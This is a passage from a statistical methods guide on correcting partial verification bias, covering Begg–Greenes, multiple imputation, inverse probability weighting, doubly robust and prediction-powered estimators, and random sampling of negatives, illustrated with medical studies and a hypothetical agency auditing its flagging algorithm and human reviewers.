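This matters when people check an algorithm's output, because they often verify only a small sample of the negatives. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an algorithm searches the records of 1,100 patients and flags 100 as having a disease. Reviewers read 50 charts from each group and find the disease in 49 of the flagged patients and 3 of the unflagged ones. The uncorrected sensitivity is 49/52, or 94%, but the correction lowers it to 98/158, or 62%. Bhasin and colleagues report a 95% interval of 55% to 68% for the corrected figure. The variance formula gives about 36% to 88%, which is more believable because the estimate depends on only three charts.

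### Correcting the 20,000-decision example

The agency's data have three groups instead of two, because a decision can be flagged and overturned, flagged and upheld, or unflagged. The method is otherwise the same. It takes the error rate among the second-checked decisions in each group and applies it to the whole group.

| Group | Decisions | Wrong among second checks | Estimated wrong | Estimated right |
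|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged and overturned** | 240 | 200 of 240 (83.3%) | 200 | 40 |
| **Flagged and upheld** | 760 | 8 of 152 (5.3%) | 40 | 720 |
| **Unflagged** | 19,000 | 6 of 950 (0.63%) | 120 | 18,880 |
| **Total** | 20,000 | | 360 | 19,640 |

The agency therefore made about 360 wrong decisions, not the 214 that its second checks found. The three measures change as follows.

| Measure | Second checks pooled | Corrected |
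|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity of the flag** | 208/214 = 97% | 240/360 = 67% |
| **Sensitivity of the reviewers** | 200/208 = 96% | 200/240 = 83% |
| **System capture rate** | 200/214 = 93% | 200/360 = 56% |

Of the estimated 160 missed errors, 120 never reached a reviewer. Even perfect reviewers would raise the capture rate only to 67%, so the agency would gain more from improving the flag or flagging more decisions than from retraining its staff. That conclusion depends heavily on the six errors found among the unflagged decisions, each of which represents 20 errors in the estimate. A later section shows how uncertain the estimate is.

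The correction also makes reviewers' mistakes look less harmful. Reviewers reversed 40 correct decisions, which is 3.5% of the correct decisions in the pooled checks but 0.2% of the estimated total of 19,640.

Even an analyst interested only in the flag needs to group decisions by the reviewers' verdicts as well, because the formula assumes that checked and unchecked decisions in the same group have the same error rate. That assumption is false for the flagged decisions as a whole. The agency checked every overturned decision but only one in five of the upheld ones, so overturned decisions, most of which really were wrong, are heavily overrepresented among the checks. Checkers found 208 errors in 392 second checks of flagged decisions, a rate of 53%. Applying that rate to all 1,000 flagged decisions gives 531 errors instead of 240, and an estimated sensitivity for the flag of 82% instead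 of 67%.

### What the correction assumes

Within each group, whether a case receives the reference standard must be unrelated to whether the condition is present. In symbols, P(V=1 | T, D=1) = P(V=1 | T, D=0) for each test result. For the agency, an upheld decision must be as likely to get a second check if it is wrong as if it is correct, and the same must hold for overturned and unflagged decisions.

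Verification rates can differ between groups, but every group must have some verified cases, which the clear PET scans did not. The number of verified cases affects the precision of the estimate, not its validity.

The method works when the assumption is true. *Correcting for partial verification bias* (2011) describes simulations with the records of 1,292 patients from a study of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. The researchers deleted some of the reference standard results by various rules and then tried to recover the test's accuracy. The correction succeeded when they knew which rule had been used. The researchers recommend multiple imputation when the reasons for missing results are complex or unknown.

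The agency knows its rule for choosing second checks because it drew them at random within each group. The heart-scan researchers don't know theirs, because doctors decided which patients had angiography. If those doctors went by unrecorded hunches, as the doctors in the 500-patient example may have done, the scan's true sensitivity could be higher than 82%.

The stress echocardiography study that Alonzo reproduces illustrates this worry. Of the 407 patients with a negative result, only 28 were verified, and 15 of those had coronary disease. The correction applies that rate to all 407, which lowers sensitivity from 74% to 24%. It is hard to believe that over half of the patients with a negative result had serious narrowing of the arteries. Doctors more likely chose to verify the 28 who seemed most ill. A later section covers what an analyst can still conclude when the assumption is in doubt.

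### Adding covariates

Sometimes the assumption is false for a whole group but reasonable within smaller ones. Among patients with a negative scan, older ones may be more likely both to have angiography and to have heart disease. If the doctors' choices depended only on the scan result and whether the patient was over 60, verified patients in each age group would still represent unverified patients in that group with the same scan result.

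To correct for this, the analyst stratifies the cases by test result and age band, applies each stratum's disease rate to everyone in it, and adds up the strata before calculating sensitivity and specificity. Characteristics used this way are called covariates.

Arifin and Yusof did this for the heart scans with two age bands, under 60 and 60 or over. Corrected sensitivity rose from 81.9% to 84.0%, while specificity stayed at about 59%. The estimated number of diseased patients with a negative scan fell from 144 to about 120. The positive predictive value fell from 45.7% to 44.4%, and the negative predictive value rose from 88.6% to 90.5%. These shifts are consistent with de Groot and colleagues' warning that predictive values are also biased when something other than the test result affects referral. All these changes are small compared with the standard error of 6 percentage points for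 sensitivity.

#### When strata become thin

Each added covariate multiplies the number of strata, and soon some strata contain hardly any verified cases. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, stratified by three screening tests for prostate cancer (MRI, ultrasound and PSA). Each test could be positive or negative, which made eight strata. Men were advised to have a biopsy if any test was positive, and 403 men had complete results.

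Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, because software had flagged a suspicious area on his MRI scan. The biopsy found no clinically significant cancer, so the correction counted the other 220 as free of it too and put MRI's sensitivity at 88%. If the biopsy had found clinically significant cancer, the correction would have counted all 220 as having it, and the estimate would have been about 7%.

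Day and colleagues consider the method usable here because the stratum had one verified case. One case lets the formula produce a number, but is too few to make that number trustworthy. Their confidence interval for MRI, 69% to 100%, does not reflect this problem. They calculated it with the bootstrap, which resamples only the observed results, and because this one man's biopsy was negative, no resample can include a positive biopsy from the stratum. They do repeat the advice that studies should verify a random share of people with negative results.

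An agency would quickly face the same problem. With 20 reviewers, 10 types of case and 4 quarters of the year, the upheld decisions alone would fall into 800 strata. The agency has 152 second checks to spread among them, so most strata would have none.

#### Using logistic regression instead

Alonzo and Pepe (2005), in *Assessing accuracy of a continuous screening test*, proposed estimators that avoid this difficulty by predicting the disease rate from a statistical model. Arifin and Yusof call one of these the extended Begg–Greenes method and use it for tests with only two results. The analyst fits a logistic regression to the verified cases. With one covariate X, the model is:

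log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X

Here p is the probability that the condition is present, and the β values are coefficients estimated from the data. The analyst then uses the model to calculate a probability pᵢ for every case i, verified or not, and adds up the probabilities:

Sensitivity = Σ Tᵢpᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Specificity = Σ (1 − Tᵢ)(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ)

The sum of the pᵢ is the expected number of cases with the condition, so the first formula is again the share of those cases that tested positive. For the agency, p is the probability that a decision was wrong, and the model needs a separate term for each of the three groups. The capture rate is the sum of p over the overturned decisions divided by the sum of p over all 20,000 decisions.

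This method gives exactly the same answer as stratifying if every covariate is categorical and the model includes all their interactions with each other and with the test result. Leaving some interactions out lets the model use data from other strata to estimate the error rate in a stratum with few second checks. This requires assuming, for example, that being a complicated case multiplies the odds of error by the same factor among upheld and unflagged decisions. The model can also use a continuous covariate, such as the algorithm's score, without dividing it into bands.

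This approach also assumes that the disease model is correct, and Alonzo warns that the corrected estimates are biased if it is wrong. A small number of positive findings also limits how many covariates the model can include. Day and colleagues cite a common guideline of at least ten cases with the condition for each variable. They had 16 cancers for three variables, so in a related analysis they used Firth's correction, a penalty that reduces the bias of logistic regression in small samples.

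The agency's second checks found 214 errors, but 200 of them were in overturned decisions, where every case was verified and there is nothing to estimate. The other 14 were in upheld and unflagged decisions. By the same guideline, 14 errors are enough for about one covariate.

### Which covariates matter in human oversight

An agency with so few errors to work with must choose its covariates carefully. It has to include any covariate that affects both the chance of a second check and the chance of an error within the same group. It can leave out a covariate that affects only one of these without biasing the estimate. For example, if managers check more of the decisions made on Mondays, the agency can leave out the day of the week as long as Monday's decisions are as likely to be wrong as the rest.

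Leaving out the wrong covariate brings the bias back. For example, suppose 200 of the 760 upheld decisions concern self-employed applicants, whose income is harder to work out. The agency's managers send half of these for a second check, but only one in ten of the others, instead of sampling at random.

| Upheld decisions | Total | Second checks | Found wrong | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
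| **Self-employed applicants** | 200 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| **Other applicants** | 560 | 56 | 2 | 20 |

Stratifying by type of applicant gives 40 missed errors among the upheld decisions, as before. An analyst who ignores the type of applicant finds 12 errors in 156 checks and applies that rate, 7.7%, to all 760 decisions. This raises the estimate to 58 missed errors and lowers the reviewers' estimated sensitivity from 83% to 77%. If the managers had instead preferred simple files because those are quicker to re-read, the bias would have made the reviewers look better than they were.

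The medical studies stratify by such things as age and the results of other tests. Bhasin and colleagues advise doing the same with any characteristic that may go together with an algorithm's performance. In human oversight, four are likely to affect both checking and error:

- **Case type.** Complicated files contain more errors, and quality teams tend to look at them more often.
- **Reviewer.** Managers may re-check more of a new reviewer's work, and a new reviewer may also let more errors stand. This covariate exists only for flagged decisions, because no reviewer saw the others.
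- **Algorithm score.** Unflagged decisions that came close to the threshold are probably wrong more often than those far below it. A checker who looks for near misses will find an error rate that is too high for the other unflagged decisions.
- **Time.** An agency may do most of its second checks just after a change in the rules or the software, when errors are unusually common. The rate from those weeks would overstate the number of missed errors in the rest of the year.

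The agency must have these details for every decision, including unchecked ones, because the method places each unchecked decision in a stratum or calculates a probability for it. Anything a checker discovers only while re-examining a file therefore can't serve as a covariate.

If the agency selects cases at random within each of the three groups, none of this is necessary for the overall estimate. An agency that deliberately samples some case types more heavily can still get a valid estimate if it stratifies the analysis by case type.

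## Multiple imputation and weighting

The Begg–Greenes correction fills in the missing counts in the table with averages. Multiple imputation assigns each unverified case a definite status, drawn at random with a suitable probability, and repeats this many times to see how much the estimate varies. Weighting leaves out the unverified cases and gives the verified cases more weight to make up for them. All three methods assume that results are missing at random, and they give nearly the same answer on a simple table. Their answers can differ when covariates matter or when part of the analyst's model is wrong.

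### How multiple imputation works

Harel and Zhou (2005), in *Multiple Imputation for Correcting Verification Bias*, were the first to apply the method to this problem. With logistic regression, it has five steps:

1. **Model the truth.** Using only the verified cases, the analyst estimates the probability that the condition is present, given the index test result and any covariates.
2. **Draw a plausible model.** The estimated coefficients are uncertain, so she draws a new set at random from the range that the data support.
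3. **Draw a status for each unverified case.** If the model gives a patient a 20% probability of disease, the computer marks him as diseased with a probability of 20%.
4. **Measure accuracy.** She calculates sensitivity and specificity from the completed table, as if every case had been verified.
5. **Repeat and pool.** She repeats steps 2 to 4 and combines the results.

Arifin and Yusof follow a rule of thumb that the number of completed data sets should roughly equal the percentage of cases with missing results. They made 85 for the heart-scan data, in which 82% of patients had no angiography.

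Step 2 is easy to leave out, and the procedure that Day and colleagues describe for their prostate study uses the same fitted coefficients in every repetition. In the heart scan data, 5 of the 44 verified patients with a negative scan had disease, and another 1,221 patients with a negative scan were unverified. If the analyst fixes the disease rate at 5/44, the number of unverified patients marked as diseased varies between repetitions with a standard deviation of about 11. But a rate based on 44 patients has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points, or about 58 of the unverified patients. Leaving out step 2 would therefore make the confidence interval far too narrow.

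Step 3 must be a random draw. An analyst who gave each patient the more likely status would mark every unverified patient with a negative scan as healthy. Something like this may have happened in one version of Day and colleagues' imputation, which used Firth's correction. Of the 88 men who had a positive MRI scan and a biopsy, 14 had clinically significant cancer. Another nine men had a positive scan but no biopsy, so random draws should assign cancer to one or two of them on average. The Firth version assigned cancer to none of the 237 unverified men, and it estimated MRI's sensitivity at 87.5%, the same as the uncorrected figure. The version with ordinary logistic regression estimated it at 82%.

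### Pooling with Rubin's rules

The statistician Donald Rubin worked out how to combine the results. Let Qⱼ be the sensitivity in completed data set j, Uⱼ its ordinary sampling variance, and m the number of data sets.

- Pooled estimate: Q̄ = (1/m) Σ Qⱼ
- Within-imputation variance: W = (1/m) Σ Uⱼ
- Between-imputation variance: B = [1/(m − 1)] Σ (Qⱼ − Q̄)²
- Total variance: W + (1 + 1/m)B

W is the uncertainty that would remain if every patient had been verified, and B is the extra uncertainty from the missing results. The factor 1 + 1/m allows for the limited number of repetitions. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of Q̄. The exact multiplier comes from a t-distribution with (m − 1)[1 + W/((1 + 1/m)B)]² degrees of freedom.

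For the heart scans, Arifin and Yusof obtained these estimates of sensitivity:

| Covariates | Begg–Greenes | Multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 81.9% | 80.3% |
| **Age** | 84.0% | 81.8% |

Without covariates, the imputed estimate has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points and an interval from 67% to 94%, close to the Begg–Greenes interval. About 800 patients have disease in a typical completed data set, so W alone would give a standard error of 1.4 points. B therefore supplies about 96% of the total variance. Multiple imputation does not create information about the unverified patients, and Rubin's rules keep the completed tables from making the estimate look more precise than it is.

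The small gap between the two methods probably comes from step 2. The software draws coefficients on the log-odds scale, and a symmetrical spread around a low disease rate on that scale becomes skewed when converted to probabilities, which raises the average. Among patients with a negative scan, the average disease rate was 13.1% in the completed data sets and 11.4% among the verified patients, and this extra imputed disease lowers the estimated sensitivity.

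### When both methods agree and may both be wrong

*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022) compared the methods on 1,820 breast tumours from a French cancer centre. The index test examined cells drawn through a fine needle, and the reference standard was histology, the examination of a tissue sample. Histology was available for 95% of the tumours that tested positive on the index test but only 18% of those that tested negative.

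The needle test's sensitivity fell from 97% before correction to 86% with Begg–Greenes and 87% with multiple imputation. The imputation model included the patient's age, the tumour's size, side and location, and a score for how suspicious it looked on imaging.

This agreement doesn't show that either figure is right, because both methods assume that tumours with and without histology differed only in ways the recorded information captured. The study contains some evidence against that assumption. Doctors followed 472 of the tumours that had a negative needle test and no histology, usually with 18 months of imaging, and only one proved malignant. At the rate found by histology, about 80 would have been. Imaging can miss cancers, but it would have had to miss almost all of them to explain this gap. The uncorrected 97% may therefore be closer to the truth than either corrected figure.

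### The dispute over Begg–Greenes

Harel and Zhou also argued, in a 2006 paper in *Statistics in Medicine*, that imputation was much more accurate than Begg–Greenes. Their most striking example was diaphanography, a breast examination that shines light through the tissue. Of 900 patients, 67 tested positive and only 88 had a biopsy. The Begg–Greenes estimate of sensitivity was 28%, while five versions of multiple imputation gave 71% or 72%. They concluded that Begg–Greenes badly underestimated sensitivity.

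De Groot, Janssen and colleagues (2008), in *Multiple imputation to correct for partial verification bias revisited*, found that multiple imputation and the Begg–Greenes method gave similar results, and that a computational error had caused the difference reported earlier. Harel and Zhou (2008), in *Correction*, acknowledged that their program had mistakenly added up the columns of the table instead of the rows. The figures they had published as sensitivity and specificity for imputation were therefore the positive and negative predictive values. The counts confirm this, since 26 of the 37 biopsied patients with a positive test (70%) had cancer. In the corrected table, sensitivity is 29% with Begg–Greenes and 29% to 30% with imputation.

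The *Correction* mentions only the breast data, but the paper's other example, a liver scan, seems to contain the same error. Imputation gave a sensitivity of 87% for the liver scan, against 84% for Begg–Greenes, and the positive predictive value among verified patients was 88%. Arifin and Yusof (2025) reanalysed the liver data in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* and got sensitivities of 83.4% with imputation and 83.6% with Begg–Greenes.

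De Groot and colleagues were therefore right about the estimates. Harel and Zhou's simulations do not show Begg–Greenes underestimating sensitivity either, although they maintained that their conclusions still held because they came from those simulations. When the true sensitivity was 90%, Begg–Greenes averaged between 90% and 91%, closer than any version of imputation. In simulations modelled on the breast data, with a true sensitivity of 30%, both methods overestimated it, whereas Harel and Zhou had claimed that Begg–Greenes underestimates it. With 3,000 patients, imputation was closer, averaging 31% to 32% compared with 35% for Begg–Greenes.

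Harel and Zhou's case for imputation is stronger on confidence intervals. In simulated studies of 50 patients, with the true sensitivity set at 95%, the Begg–Greenes 95% interval contained the true value only 33% of the time. The interval from the version of imputation they recommend contained it 93% of the time. However, under the settings they chose, only about 33% of such studies would include a verified false negative. In studies without one, the Begg–Greenes variance formula divides by zero, which probably explains most of the failures. The recommended version avoids this problem by adding half a case to the counts, and an analyst could make a similar adjustment to Begg–Greenes.

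### Inverse probability weighting

Weighting uses the chance of being verified instead of the chance of having the disease. Doctors sent 427 of the 1,423 patients with a positive heart scan for angiography, so each verified patient in that group stands for 3.3 patients, which is their sampling weight. They sent only 44 of the 1,265 with a negative scan, so each of those 44 has a weight of 28.75. With these weights, the 195 verified patients with a positive scan and disease count as 650, and the 5 with a negative scan and disease count as 144. Sensitivity is 650/794, or 81.9%, the same as with Begg–Greenes.

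In general, write πᵢ for case i's probability of being verified. The formula is:

Sensitivity = Σ TᵢVᵢDᵢ/πᵢ ÷ Σ VᵢDᵢ/πᵢ

Vᵢ is zero for unverified cases, so they drop out of both sums. If the analyst estimates πᵢ as the share of cases verified in each test-result group, the formula reduces to Begg–Greenes. Accordingly, the two methods gave identical results in all of Arifin and Yusof's 2025 simulations.

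Their intervals for the breast data do differ, at 13% to 45% for Begg–Greenes and 18% to 55% for weighting. A likely reason is that Arifin and Yusof calculated one interval with a symmetrical formula and the other with the bootstrap. They suggest that modelling disease and modelling verification may give different results in such data, but the two estimators are algebraically the same here.

Begg–Greenes and weighting can give different estimates when the analyst adds covariates without making a stratum for every combination of their values. Begg–Greenes then depends on a good model of who has the disease, while weighting depends on a good model of who gets verified. An agency may find verification easier to model, because it can write down its own rules for choosing cases to check. The danger with weighting is that a single case can get a very large weight. In the prostate study, the only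 biopsied man with three negative screening tests would have a weight of 221.

### Doubly robust estimation

An analyst who has both models can combine them. The doubly robust estimator that Alonzo describes replaces each case's unknown status with:

pᵢ + Vᵢ(Dᵢ − pᵢ)/πᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability that the condition is present in case i. Each unverified case is assigned the value pᵢ. For each verified case, the analyst adds to pᵢ the difference between the verified status (1 or 0) and pᵢ, multiplied by the sampling weight. Sensitivity is the sum of these values over the cases that tested positive divided by their sum over all cases.

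The estimator is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the data grow, if either the disease model or the weighting model is correct. If the disease model is correct, its errors average out to zero, so wrong weights do not bias the estimate. If the weights are correct, the weighted verified cases can be used to estimate the average prediction error, which the second term removes.

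In the earlier example, managers checked more of the upheld decisions about self-employed applicants. Stratifying by type of applicant gave an estimate of 40 missed errors, and ignoring it gave 58. The table shows what each method estimates if the analyst leaves the type of applicant out of one model or both.

| Applicant type left out of | Error model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
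| **Error model** | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| **Checking model** | 40 | 58 | 40 |
| **Both models** | 58 | 58 | 58 |

In the top row, the error model predicts a 7.7% error rate for every decision, or 58 errors in all. Weighting the prediction errors adds about 5 for self-employed applicants and subtracts about 23 for the others, which brings the total back to 40.

Alonzo and Pepe recommended this estimator for practical use after finding that it stayed unbiased when one model was wrong. It does not protect against bias in the case in the bottom row, which applies if managers chose files on a hunch that nobody recorded.

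### Rebuilding the data by resampling

Arifin and Yusof also propose two methods that use the weights to rebuild a full-sized data set. Both methods draw cases from the verified group with replacement, with probability proportional to each case's sampling weight, until the sample is as large as the original study. They repeat this 1,000 times and average the results. The second method also balances the draws so that half of the cases have the disease, which should make the estimate of sensitivity more precise when the disease is rare.

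They tested both methods on simulated studies of 200 and 1,000 patients, in which 80% of positive cases and 40% of negative ones were verified. Both were usually less biased and more precise than an earlier resampling method that rebuilt only the verified part of the data, but neither improved on the simpler corrections. In one setting with 1,000 patients, a prevalence of 10% and a true sensitivity of 60%, the standard errors were 9.9 percentage points for the earlier method, 8.0 and 6.7 for the new ones, and 6.5 for Begg–Greenes.

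Resampling is convenient because an analyst can run any standard calculation on the rebuilt data, except that the balanced version gives wrong predictive values because it changes how common the disease is. Neither version adds information, because every case in the rebuilt data is a copy of a verified one.

Multiple imputation did worst in the simulations with a rare disease, few patients and a sensitive test. With 200 patients, a prevalence of 10%, and a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%, its sensitivity estimates averaged 77.7%, compared with 83.0% for Begg–Greenes. Both averages were too low partly because Arifin and Yusof discarded simulated studies that had an empty cell in the table, which removed many of those in which the test missed nobody. Even when every patient was verified, the average was only 87.4%. Arifin and Yusof call imputation's extra bias unexpected. The lopsided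 draws that probably lowered the heart-scan estimate may explain it, since they matter most when few verified patients with a negative test have the disease. With 1,000 patients, imputation's average rose to 88.7%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a close relative of the doubly robust estimator in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), for settings where a machine-learning model can label every case but people can label only a small share. In its simplest form, the analyst averages the model's predictions over all cases and adds the average of label minus prediction in a random sample that people have labelled. This is the doubly robust formula with the same πᵢ for every case.

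Suppose the agency has a language model re-read all 19,000 unflagged decisions, and the model marks 320 as wrong, including 15 of the 950 in the random sample. The human checkers find six errors in that sample, as before, and the model marked five of them. Each sampled decision represents 20 unflagged decisions, so the estimate is 320 + 20 × (6 − 15), or 140 errors, compared with 120 from the human checks alone.

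The predictions make the standard error of this estimate about 35% larger than with the human checks alone, because the model's ten false alarms in the sample add more noise than its five correct marks remove. A later version, PPI++ (2023), by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, multiplies every prediction by a number λ, chosen to minimize the variance. If λ is zero, the predictions have no influence. Here the best value is about one third, which gives an estimate of 127 errors and a standard error about 15% smaller than with the human checks alone.

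Zrnic and Candès extended the approach in two ways. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) trains the model on the human labels, split into parts so that no case's prediction comes from a model trained on that case's label. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) collects more human labels for cases where the model's predictions are uncertain, and uses inverse probability weights to correct for the uneven selection.

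### What belongs in the imputation model for oversight

An agency that imputes missing second checks must include both the flag and the reviewer's verdict in the imputation model, just as it must group decisions by both for Begg–Greenes. Without the verdict, the model would impute far too many errors among the upheld decisions, and the reviewers' estimated sensitivity would fall from 83% to 38%.

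The rule for choosing other covariates is also the same as for Begg–Greenes. A covariate that predicts errors without affecting who gets checked isn't necessary, but it can make the estimate more precise.

The algorithm's score is available for every decision and probably predicts the errors the algorithm was built to recognise, but it can be low for decisions with other errors. Suppose the algorithm can't read handwritten tenancy agreements, so files with mistakes in the rent get low scores. The agency checks only unflagged decisions that scored just below the threshold and finds that 5% are wrong. A logistic regression on the score might then predict an error rate of 0.1% for the 18,000 decisions with lower scores, or 18 errors. If mistakes in the rent bring the actual rate to 0.5%, there are 90 errors.

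Repeating the imputation would not reveal the mistake, since every completed data set would come from the same kind of curve. Rubin's rules account for uncertainty about the curve's coefficients but not for the chance that the curve has the wrong shape. In Farahat's study of job postings, imputing the true labels from the language model's confidence could similarly have hidden many of the remote jobs the model missed.

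Using a second language model to predict errors helps only if it can detect errors the first one misses. If it also can't read the tenancy agreements, it will underestimate errors in the same files. The score or the second model is much safer to use within a doubly robust or prediction-powered estimate. If people check a random sample that includes low-scoring decisions, the correction term removes the bias on average, and errors that the models miss only make the estimate less precise.

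### When imputation is worth the trouble

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) counts 48 statistical methods for imputing missing reference standard results or correcting the bias they cause. It finds few clinical studies that used them and suggests that their complexity may be one reason. The agency needs nothing more complicated than Begg–Greenes for its random sample from three groups. Imputation would give about the same estimate, but it would add some simulation noise and require someone to defend the model.

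Imputation is useful when the covariates also have gaps, for example when some files don't record the reviewer, because it can fill in several incomplete variables at once. El Chamieh and colleagues used it this way for 154 needle tests whose results were neither positive nor negative. Imputing those results gave a sensitivity of 94.6%, while leaving them out gave 97.0%. Completed data sets are also convenient for an agency that wants many measures from the same data, such as capture rates by region and by the amount of money at stake.

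Day and colleagues prefer imputation when several tests decide who is verified, because Begg–Greenes needs a separate calculation for every combination of results. But the imputation model they fitted to their own data had no interactions between the three tests, so it estimated the cancer rate among men with three negative results mainly from men with at least one positive result. Begg–Greenes estimated that rate from the one biopsied man in the group, which at least makes the lack of evidence easy to see.

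*Correcting for partial verification bias* recommends imputation when the reasons for missing results are complex or unknown. This advice is sound only if the records contain those reasons. If doctors or managers acted on something they didn't record, standard imputation is biased for the same reason as the Begg–Greenes method, as the breast tumours with a negative needle test suggest.

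## Checking a random sample of the negative cases

The corrections described so far work only if verified cases resemble unverified ones with the same test result. Nobody can confirm this resemblance when doctors or managers choose which cases to verify. If a computer instead draws the cases at random, any difference between the two groups is due to chance, because the draw cannot depend on unrecorded details of a case.

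In the example of 20,000 decisions, every unflagged decision had a 5% chance of a second check, whether it was right or wrong. P(V=1 | T, D=1) therefore equals P(V=1 | T, D=0), as the Begg–Greenes correction requires. The chance also did not depend on characteristics that nobody recorded, such as whether a file contains a handwritten letter. The procedure itself ensures that the data are missing at random, without any assumption about people's motives. Statisticians call an estimate design-based when it relies only on known chances of selection.

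An organisation needs to sample the negative cases to put a useful upper limit on the number of missed errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* for filters that select documents for human review. Someone who checks only the selected documents gets the same data whether none or all of the other documents are relevant. Any upper limit that holds in both situations must therefore allow for all of them being relevant.

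### The estimate and its margin of error

Suppose there are N negative cases and an analyst draws m of them at random, without replacement. If c of the m have the condition, each stands for N/m cases, which is the sampling weight:

Estimated missed cases M = c × N/m

With p = c/m for the rate in the sample and f = m/N for the share of cases sampled, the estimated variance is:

Var(M) = N² × (1 − f) × p(1 − p) / (m − 1)

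The factor 1 − f is the finite-population correction. It falls to zero when the sample includes every negative case, because no uncertainty about those cases remains. For a 5% sample, it lowers the standard error by only about 2.5%. Precision therefore depends mainly on the number of cases checked rather than their share of the total, and 950 checks would measure the error rate among 190,000 unflagged decisions almost as precisely as among 19,000. An agency that wants to predict next year's error rate should leave the correction out, because its sample doesn't come from next year's decisions.

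If reviewers or the test found a cases, and the analyst has verified all the positives, sensitivity is a/(a + M). Its standard error is approximately:

SE(sensitivity) = a/(a + M)² × SE(M)

Tang and colleagues derive these formulas for algorithms that search health records. They calculate the confidence interval on the log-odds scale and then convert it back to a percentage, which keeps the limits between 0% and 100%.

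The agency misses errors in both unflagged and upheld decisions. A check of 950 unflagged decisions found six errors, which gives an estimate of 120 missed errors in that group, with a standard error of 48. A check of 152 upheld decisions found eight, which gives an estimate of 40, with a standard error of 12. Because the two samples are independent, their variances add, and the estimated total is 160 missed errors with a standard error of 49.

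| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity of the flag** | 67% | 48% to 81% |
| **Sensitivity of the reviewers** | 83% | 73% to 90% |
| **System capture rate** | 56% | 41% to 70% |

After 1,342 second checks, the agency can't tell whether its system catches well under half of all wrong decisions or more than two thirds. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the six errors among the unflagged decisions. If the checkers had happened to find three, the estimated capture rate would have been 67%. If they had found twelve, it would have been 42%.

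### A test on patients whose charts had all been read

Tang and colleagues tested the method in simulations and then on real patients. In both, they verified every patient the algorithm flagged and a random sample of the rest.

The simulations covered 162 combinations of disease prevalence, algorithm accuracy and sample size, with 2,000 simulated studies of 3,000 patients for each. Pooling the verified patients without weights overstated sensitivity by 0.129 on average and understated specificity by 0.381. With the sampling weights, the average error in sensitivity fell to about 0.005, and 96% of the 95% intervals contained the true value. Sensitivity was still slightly overstated because it does not change linearly with the number of missed cases. In the agency's example, finding one fewer error among the unflagged decisions would raise the capture rate by 3.3 points, while finding one more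 would lower it by 2.9 points.

The real patients had undergone breast cancer surgery at Duke University's hospitals. An algorithm called RECUR used diagnosis codes and treatment records to predict whether the cancer had come back. The researchers had read all 3,336 charts, so they could compare estimates from a random sample with the true values. Of these patients, 2,503 had enough follow-up to assess recurrence within three years. The cancer had returned in that time in 108 of them, and RECUR had found 68 of those, a sensitivity of 0.63.

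They then pretended not to know the outcomes of the unflagged patients and drew 500 random samples of 125 from this group. The average estimate was 0.655, close to the true value. But the middle 95% of the estimates ran from about 0.45 to 0.87, so a team with a single sample could have concluded that the algorithm missed over half of all recurrences or only one in eight.

The estimates vary widely because each sample contains few missed recurrences. RECUR missed 40 recurrences among 2,367 unflagged patients, so a sample of 125 contains about two of them on average, and each one found counts as 19 in the estimate. By the formula above, a sample with one missed recurrence gives a sensitivity of 78%, one with two gives 64%, and one with four gives 47%. For recurrence within five years, which was more common, samples of 175 charts gave a narrower range of 56% to 85% around a true sensitivity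 of 68%.

Tang and colleagues chose these sample sizes with a planning method that an agency could copy. Before anyone reads a chart, the analyst adds up the algorithm's predicted probabilities for the unflagged patients to guess how many cases it missed. She then calculates how wide the interval would be for each possible sample size. The guess comes from the algorithm being evaluated, so if the algorithm gives low probabilities to the kinds of error it can't recognise, the plan will be based on too few missed cases.

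### Sending more checks to the riskier cases

If missed cases are concentrated among patients with high risk scores, it seems wasteful to spend most of the checks on patients with low scores. A method named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman divides a fixed number of checks among risk groups so as to make the variance as small as possible. The number of checks in group h is proportional to:

N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h))

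Here N_h is the size of the group and p_h is the rate of missed cases in it. Each group has its own sampling weight, so uneven sampling does not bias the estimate.

The gain is modest. Suppose that half of the agency's 120 unflagged errors are in the 1,900 decisions with the highest scores. The error rate there is nine times the rate in the other 17,100, but the formula assigns the high-scoring group only about 235 of the 950 checks. This is because the square root reduces the contrast between the groups, and the larger group still contains 60 errors. The standard error falls by 11%, from 48 errors to 42.

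An agency also has to find out where the errors are before it can concentrate its sample there. Tang and colleagues used a random pilot sample of 75 charts to estimate the rate in five risk groups, and switched to Neyman allocation only if the variance ratio predicted from the pilot was above 1.10. In simulations with a strong risk signal, this reduced the typical error of the estimates by about 4%. In the breast cancer data it made no consistent difference. At three years, the typical error in sensitivity was 0.137 with the adaptive method and 0.136 with simple random sampling. The corresponding figures were 0.108 and 0.111 at four years, and 0.082 and 0.080 at five.

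In these data, even an analyst who knew the true rate in every group could have cut the standard error by only about 4% at three years and 10% at five. The pilot of 75 charts was also too small to show where the missed recurrences were, since it contained about 1.3 of them on average. Tang and colleagues recommend simple random sampling as the default, with the adaptive method as an option.

### When the draw is not quite random

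In further simulations, Tang and colleagues slightly broke their rule that selection within a risk group must be random. After the pilot, the odds of being checked were 1.2 times as high for patients with the disease as for patients in the same risk group without it. Sensitivity estimates became too low, and fewer of the intervals contained the true value. This happened with both simple and adaptive sampling, since neither can detect that selection depends on disease status.

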